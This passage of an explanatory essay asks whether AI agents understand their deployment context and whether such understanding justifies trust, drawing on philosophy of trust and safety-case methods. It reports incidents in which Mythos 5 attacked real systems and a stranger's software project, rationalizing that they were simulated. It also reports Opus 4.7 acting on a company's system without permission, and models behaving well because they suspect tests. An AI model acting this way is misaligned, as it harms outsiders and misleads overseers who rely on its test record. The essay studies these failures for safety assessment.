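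The calculation also favors the replica, because it assumes that the designers built every feature needed to produce the observations. If there is only a 50% chance that they built the feature behind each one, the probability of each observation in the replica falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and after five observations the probability that the model is on the real internet is about 91%. Mythos 5 seems not to have made this adjustment. It assumed that the designers had included even security scanners that installed its software, much as the test-copy agent might decide that its test system prints sample invoices.

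Even on the generous version, the five observations raise the probability that Mythos 5 was on the real internet from 5% to 25%, and none of them lowers it. Yet as Mythos 5 went on, it became less willing to acknowledge that its actions might have real effects. The difficulty of ruling out a perfect replica can excuse some remaining doubt, but it doesn't excuse Mythos 5 for becoming more confident that it was in a simulation.

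### What a small chance of harm should change

A model does not have to settle whether its surroundings are real before deciding what to do. Let *p* be the probability that they are real, *B* the benefit of continuing if they are simulated, and *H* the harm of continuing if they are real. If nothing else matters, continuing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

If there is a 5% chance that the system is real, the model should stop when the harm would be more than 19 times as large as the benefit. Here the benefit was a solved exercise and the harm was a break-in at a company, which is surely worse by a much larger factor. Lowering the figure to 2%, as Mythos 5 did when challenged, only raises the threshold to 49 times. At the 25% in the calculation above, the threshold is three times.

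During a security test, a model that is unsure whether a system is real could keep attacking the machine it was assigned and leave alone anything that might belong to someone else. Stopping the whole exercise at every doubt might make the model useless for this work, since designers make practice targets realistic on purpose.

Developers can make this choice easier. In replays where researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four steps of finding its target gone. Anthropic now also advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim is wrong, it commits the model to something false, while an instruction still applies after the model discovers that it is online.

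### False belief, rationalization or indifference

What a model says it believes can differ from what it acts on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In tests where the model continued work it had already treated as sabotage in its reasoning, its actions diverged from its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models, and the institute does not know why.

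Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation could have been a sincere mistake. It could also have been a rationalization, in that the model concluded this because doing so let it continue the task. Or the model may have been indifferent, and would have acted in much the same way whether it thought its surroundings were real or simulated.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a sincere mistake, although its mistake was about permission. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, as one would expect if the model already knew this. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the system. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model was still careless, since it questioned who owned the system or whether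 it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that its permission did not extend to a real company's system.

Additional evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, which suggests indifference to whether the systems were real. In five places, the model also responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. But these steps were practical, not harmful, and the model gave up its plan when one line indicated that the machine was live, which a fully indifferent model would not have done.

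The case for rationalization is stronger, and another incident supports it. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model reasoning that the software site GitHub was "genuinely real". The model still concluded that the people it was dealing with there were part of the test.

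*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons the model gave for this. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which the model inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same files, so the file was no evidence either way. The paper lists 15 clearly invalid kinds of justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have pointed the other way at least occasionally. Mythos 5 also used these justifications more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

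The researchers then edited the summary that the model was working from, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. This resembles the Llama model that used a false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected the same law when criticizing a text. Mythos 5 seems to have held one view of its situation while answering questions and another, or none, while working.

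Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested showed a similar gap, but its size depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. These experiments also took place in simulations, and some of the models may have noticed this.

Evidence from Mythos 5's internal activity is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language to examine 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them, the tool's output described the surroundings as real. This is consistent with the model privately doubting its own claim, but such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

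Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, partly because its employees found that version more useful, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, training with a broader set of these exercises lowered the median score for biased reasoning to 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model. If learning to accept failure reduces the bias, the bias probably had something to do with avoiding failure.

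These explanations can be combined. People often believe things because it suits them to, and these are still beliefs. Most plausibly, Mythos 5 believed to some degree that it was in a simulation, its drive to finish the task kept it from revising that belief in light of the evidence, and it gave too little weight to the doubts it did have. The July explanation was right that the model had misunderstood its situation, but it left out the model's own part in the error.

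### Whether the models understood their situation

Mythos 5 did not understand its deployment context. Its picture of that context was intelligible and supported a long, skilful plan, but the model was wrong about whether its actions had real effects, which is central on almost any account of understanding. It also failed the test of explaining a real event, because it attributed the scanners' behaviour to a script.

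This verdict would need some qualification if the model's internal states did represent the systems as real. On a model-based account, it might then have understood more than it wrote. On an ability-based account, that information would add little to its understanding unless it could use the information, and during the run it mostly did not use it.

The internal research model lacked understanding for most of its run, then gained some when it identified the company as real and drew the right conclusion. At that point it grasped both what it was affecting and what was out of bounds. This understanding was fragile. In replays where researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped, which at least suggests that it had stopped because of the real name.

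Opus 4.7 understood more of its situation than Mythos 5 did, because it knew that the company and users were real. But like the hospital agent that orders morphine without the pharmacist's approval, it was wrong about what it was permitted to do, which is also a central part of its situation. Knowing what was real did not make its behaviour any safer.

### Telling tests from real use

Recognizing a test is a different ability from recognizing real use. A model that called everything a test would identify every test correctly but mistake all real use for testing. Most of the available evidence is about recognizing tests, because researchers can create as many tests as they like but cannot safely let models act freely on real systems.

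Models also mistake simulations for real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises that let them attack outsiders. All the services were fake, but most of the models described them as real more often than as simulated. GPT-6 Astra was the exception, describing the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs. It still tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5 and at most 8% for the others.

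Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. The assumption is usually correct and harmless during training, but a model that carries it into real work mistakes a real system for a simulation, as the test-copy agent did.

Newer Claude models took severely harmful actions less often in Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, but it is hard to tell why. Mythos 5 took such actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is unclear what they would do if they mistook real systems for a simulation.

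A model can also look safer than it is because it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct and behaves well for that reason. In Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models, which did little or no harm, raised it much more often. In its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already called for deeper investigation of models' awareness of being tested.

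A larger set of tests in November had the same problem. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Anthropic gave six models routine maintenance tasks in environments with a deliberate weakness. Four recent models misused what they found outside those environments in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The recent models also said they suspected a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers do not know whether the recent models' caution came from training or from this suspicion. If it came from suspicion, a model that correctly recognized real work as real would have less reason to be careful.

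## Whether understanding gives grounds for trust

A model may behave well in tests partly because it suspects it is being tested. If so, its record is a doubtful reason to let it work unsupervised, and its understanding of its situation might be a better one. People often trust each other on the basis of understanding. For example, a hospital lets an experienced pharmacist handle an emergency she has never faced because she understands medicines and knows how the hospital works. Whether the same reasoning works for an AI agent depends partly on what trusting one would involve.

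### Reliance and trust

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people, which she took to mean relying on their good will, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, a shopper who thinks that only fear of the security guards keeps other people from poisoning the food may still rely on the food, but she no longer trusts those people.

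Trust involves expecting someone to do what they ought to do, as well as predicting that they will. Katherine Hawley illustrates this distinction with a case that Kelp and Simion (2024) discuss in *Trustworthy AI*. Your colleague John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow and plan your lunch around it. But he doesn't owe you any, so you have no right to feel betrayed if he comes without them.

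Baier also analysed trust as a relation between two people and a thing, in which one person trusts another with something she cares about, such as a stamp collection. The person she trusts usually has some discretion in how to look after it. One reader objected that a child whose parent sends him to post a letter has no discretion. Baier answered that life is full of surprises, and gave the example of Inauguration day in Washington, when the mailboxes were sealed as a security precaution.

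This discretion has limits, and a trustworthy person has to grasp them. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may have plenty of good will, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents only left him in charge of the child. He misunderstood what his situation permits, so even on an account that puts good will first, trust requires some understanding of the situation.

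### Can people trust an AI system?

The hospital agent has no obvious good will, so on Baier's account it seems to be something people can rely on rather than trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but trust only agents, though she allowed that agents might be "natural or artificial".

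Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) denies that people can trust AI at all. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone is just predicting what they will do, whatever their motive. On the affective account, it also involves counting on their good will. On the normative account, it involves expecting them to do what they ought to do and holding them responsible if they don't. AI systems fit only the rational account, which Ryan regards as describing reliance rather than trust. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who isn't trustworthy even though the women on his staff can predict that he will treat them well, because he does so only for fear of legal sanctions.

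Ryan discusses only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. The language models inside today's agents are far more general, but this doesn't refute him. His reasons are that AI systems don't care about the people who depend on them and don't bear responsibility for what they do, and a wider range of skills changes neither. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its developers and users escape responsibility.

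Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that accounts such as Baier's require the trusted party to have too much human psychology. On their view, being trustworthy at a task means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations to do it. An AI system has obligations in a thin sense because it has a function. Obligations of this kind don't depend on a promise. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and one that fails to is malfunctioning.

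A thing's function can come from its designers' intentions or from the benefits that explain why things of its kind continue to exist. If the two conflict, the benefits take priority. For example, a cancer-detection system designed to ignore common tumours may work as intended, but it isn't trustworthy, because people keep such systems to find tumours.

Simion and Kelp contrast this with Hawley's view that being trustworthy means not failing to do what one has undertaken to do. They object that, on this view, a self-driving car would be trustworthy if it had never undertaken to drive anyone anywhere.

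Kelp and Simion add that functions give people the kind of expectation missing in John's case. The pharmacist can reasonably say that the agent *ought* to have ordered the insulin. This seems right, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the failure. Ryan is right that the pharmacist should look to the developer and the hospital.

The dispute is therefore partly about what "trust" means. For the hospital's decision, it is enough to define trusting an agent with something as leaving it in the agent's care, giving the agent some discretion and not checking every step. This definition keeps the structure of Baier's account but drops its requirement of good will. The hospital can trust an agent in this sense and still hold the agent's developer responsible.

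Simion and Kelp's account is less helpful in unusual situations, which is when an agent most needs discretion. They require a system to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car breaches no obligation.

### What a record of success supports

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that most computer simulations take far more steps than a person could survey, so trust in their results can't depend on somebody having followed how the computer reached them. They propose computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe a simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. In an example they borrow from Alvin Goldman, if a reliable machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too. That doesn't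 follow if a bad machine made today's good cup by luck.

A record of success is only one of the four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek list. Researchers can also check the program against its mathematical model and against measurements, see whether differently built simulations agree, and consult experts. Each source must itself be reliable.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the view to machine learning and gives an example in which a good record isn't enough for trust. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorized the photos. Durán argues that nobody should believe someone is a criminal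 on the basis of the network's output, however accurate it is, and doubts that the score would be as high on larger and more varied data.

A system's record also may not be enough for a user to decide what to do when she disagrees with it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism settles such disagreements only when either the system or the human expert is demonstrably more reliable, and that such cases are rare. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, where a human and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as one more sign of reliability. That could support relying on the hospital agent while a pharmacist reviews its orders, but it doesn't establish whether she can stop reviewing them.

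### The argument from understanding

The case for basing trust on understanding starts from the limits of a record:

1. A record of success supports relying on a system only in conditions like those in which it earned the record.
2. Deployment brings conditions that are different.
3. A system that understands its situation will probably adapt to them.
4. So a system's understanding supports trusting it where its record runs out.

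To see the force of the first premise, suppose the hospital agent places 300 trial orders and none of them goes wrong. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

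This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the orders the agent will place. Suppose 5% of real orders are emergencies and the trials included none. The 1% limit then applies only to the other 95% of orders. The agent could fail in every emergency without the trials revealing it, so its overall failure rate could be almost 6%. Running 3,000 trials of the same kind would lower this figure only to about 5.1%.

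The second premise is hard to deny for a hospital, because suppliers change their procedures, wards open and close, and medicines run short. The developer may also update the model, and the old record would then be that of a different system.

The third premise is plausible but needs more support. Suppose the supplier starts cancelling any order that the hospital doesn't confirm within an hour. An agent that has only learned a sequence of steps will keep sending orders that lapse, while one that understands how orders lead to deliveries can notice that the vans have stopped, look for the missing step, and tell the pharmacist. The theorems about adaptable agents don't establish this premise, because they show that an agent that adapts well has a causal model, not that an agent with a causal model will adapt well. An agent's understanding also has to cover whatever has changed. EQUATION can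 handle times that LOOK-UP's table leaves out, but it will be badly wrong about a feather.

### Aims, evidence and tools

An agent can understand its situation and use that understanding badly. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a related problem for the view that trustworthiness comes from function. As Kelp and Simion present it, the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, and it might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. They reply that the system would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching. This reply is consistent, but most viewers care about a different kind of trustworthiness.

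The argument from understanding therefore needs another premise, that the agent's aims suit its task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do. Understanding contributes to competence, but the hospital needs separate evidence of willingness. That evidence is harder to get from an agent that understands more, because an agent that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in the two. Real work with low stakes, such as ordering gloves under a spending limit, would be better evidence than a test. But an agent with bad aims might still behave well until the stakes were higher.

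Another difficulty is finding out whether an agent understands anything. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who have an accurate model of some phenomenon and a correct explanation of how the model works. They write this as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model. Testing the model can show that its predictions match what happens, and testing the explanation can show that it matches the model. Even perfect results on both tests would not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does. Scientists need other evidence for that, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

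Similarly, an agent might forecast insulin use very accurately from the day of the week, and a tool might correctly report this, even though the agent doesn't understand why patients need insulin. But the missing evidence is easier to get in a hospital than in research, where scientists often don't know how the phenomenon works. The pharmacist already knows whether the database is live and what an order does, so she can compare the agent's commitments with these facts.

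The pharmacist's evidence that the agent understands its situation also comes from particular conditions, so it has some of the same limits as a track record. But a single commitment can affect many cases. Whether the agent takes the database to be live, for example, affects every order it places there, including kinds of order that nobody has tested. The pharmacist can therefore learn more from a few good checks of that commitment than from hundreds of routine orders. Those checks support trust in new conditions only if the agent will keep the commitment there, so she also needs to know whether it depends on something that could easily change, such as the database's name.

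People also trust many tools that understand nothing. A thermostat can keep a fridge full of insulin cold during a heatwave that nobody tested it for. Durán gives the example of a microscope, whose reliability comes from the laws of optics, the knowledge of its users, and a scientific community that can accept or reject their observations. Since the understanding that supports trust in these tools belongs to people, one could conclude that the hospital should look for an agent that people understand, whether or not the agent understands anything.

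For simple tasks, this is good advice. A program that orders gloves whenever fewer than 50 boxes are left doesn't need a model of the hospital. But this approach works best when people can foresee the conditions the program will meet, and people give agents discretion partly because they can't foresee them. People also can't follow every step inside a large language model the way an engineer can follow the workings of a thermostat. The more discretion the hospital gives the agent, the more it depends on the agent's own understanding.

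### Errors that agree with one another

A coherent but false picture may deserve less trust than a patchy one. Suppose the pharmacist asks two agents three yes-or-no questions that bear on whether their orders have real effects, and each agent answers any given question wrongly 10% of the time. The patchy agent's errors are independent of one another. The coherent agent bases all three answers on a single assumption, so they are either all right or all wrong.

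| Agent | All three right | Answers conflict | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| Coherent | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The pharmacist could tell from conflicting answers that something is wrong. If the patchy agent's answers agree, the chance that they are all wrong is only about 0.14%. The coherent agent's answers always agree, so the chance that they are all wrong is still 10%. Agreement is therefore good evidence of truth only for the patchy agent, even though both agents are equally accurate on each question.

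Coherent errors also come with persuasive explanations. Robin Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance*, describes the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias in which people think they understand a complex system until asked to explain it step by step. He warns that reviewers may mistake a tool's fluent output for understanding. The test-copy agent could fluently explain why a duplicate order does no harm, and a busy reviewer might accept the explanation.

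However, coherence helps once the pharmacist can check an answer independently. Suppose she asks the supplier and finds that the agent's first answer is right. The coherent agent's other two answers must then also be right, while there is still a 19% chance that the patchy agent got at least one of them wrong. If the first answer is wrong, she has found the source of all the coherent agent's errors and may be able to correct them together.

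### Understanding in safety assurance

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use safety cases to justify decisions about whether to operate a system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Bloomfield argues that the original purpose of safety cases was to demonstrate and communicate understanding. AI tools can now help produce them quickly, and the result may look coherent even if nobody understands it. Bloomfield therefore wants assessors to examine understanding explicitly, and uses Elgin's philosophy to say what they should look for.

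One requirement is that evidence should connect the argument to reality, a connection Elgin calls "exemplification". A fabric swatch exemplifies a colour because it has that colour and also stands for it. Likewise, a test result has to be an instance of whatever the engineers cite it to show. If the hospital agent completes 300 orders on a test copy, the results exemplify its skill at filling in orders, but not care with orders that have real effects, because none of these orders had any.

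The engineers should also state their idealizations, Elgin's "felicitous falsehoods", openly in the safety case and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, one might be "The test copy behaves like the live database." That is true enough for checking whether the agent enters the right product codes. But an assessor who uses it to predict how carefully the agent will handle real orders is treating a copy as if it were live, the reverse of the test-copy agent's mistake.

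Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a procedure in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Experts first write an "Understanding Basis", which explains why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement" covering the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering.

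The decision-maker has to show that she can reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. She may defer to specialists on some points if she explains why that is reasonable. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how an evaluation works internally may be acceptable if only its result matters.

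As part of the procedure, reviewers look for "pathological coherence", which people achieve by ignoring or suppressing whatever doesn't fit. They ask, for example, whether the case becomes coherent only by narrowing the boundary of the system, and whether it absorbs anomalies too easily. One could ask the second question about the test-copy agent when it explains away an invoice.

In a 12-week trial, a team of four applied the method to a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and which wanted to use the AI model Gemini 2.5. The team began with a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and found serious objections to it that they could not resolve. They limited the proposed use to a coding agent for product developers and added controls. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision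 to invest in further controls and gather evidence. When they compared their case with guidance on human insiders, they found risks they had missed, such as the agent influencing employees.

The trial shows that people can apply the method and that it can change a decision. It is weak evidence that the method identifies who understands a system, because the team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, and because the developer of the method supported the trial.

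### The assessors' understanding and the system's own

Both proposals concern what people understand about a system, which is separate from what the system understands about its own situation. The pharmacist might know, for example, that an agent mistakes every database for a test copy. She would then understand the agent well enough to keep it away from the ordering system, even though the agent doesn't understand what its orders do.

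Conversely, an agent can understand the hospital without anyone having good evidence that it does. Kelp and Simion describe a similar case, in which a prankster spreads misleading evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is untrustworthy. Given what they know, other people shouldn't trust the trustworthy person. Likewise, the hospital shouldn't give an agent much discretion just because the agent might deserve it without anyone knowing.

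The argument from understanding to trust therefore requires both that the agent understands its situation, which helps it act well in new conditions, and that the assessors understand the agent well enough to know that it will. A safety case can improve the assessors' understanding of the agent, but not the agent's understanding of the hospital.

### What limited trust would require

The hospital can decide whether to trust the agent one task at a time. On Simion and Kelp's account, a system can be trustworthy at one task and not at another, and the context determines how strong its disposition has to be. The pharmacist could first decide whether to trust the agent with small orders for gloves, and consider insulin later.

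For each task, the pharmacist should check the commitments the agent's discretion depends on. For ordering, these include whether its orders have real effects, what it may order without approval, and whom it should ask. Asking the agent for predictions is a useful check, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be particularly important for human decision-makers too. For example, if the pharmacist asks what will arrive tomorrow, the test-copy agent will leave out everything it has ordered.

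The pharmacist should also find out whether the agent revises these commitments when it meets contrary evidence. She could test this safely by letting it place a real order for a single box of gloves. If it expected nothing to arrive, the delivery should change how it handles its next order. She shouldn't rely only on what it says about the delivery, since Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged evidence that its target was real and often attacked anyway. She should also include some weak or irrelevant evidence, because a thief could easily manipulate an agent that changes its mind at every hint.

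Finally, the agent should stop and ask when it is unsure. Suppose it is wrong about something important in 20 of 1,000 orders, and it asks about 15 of these and 30 of the other 980. The pharmacist has to answer 45 questions, but only five bad orders go out instead of 20. If the agent asked about 45 orders at random, it would catch only about one bad order on average. The number of questions therefore matters less than whether the agent is unsure about the orders it has wrong.

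The pharmacist would need to repeat these checks after an update to the model or a major change in the hospital. Having the agent ask when it is unsure can't replace them, because the test-copy agent has no doubts about the database. It might ask sensible questions about dosages and delivery dates and still send a huge trial order. A limit on order size would restrain it whatever it believed about the database.
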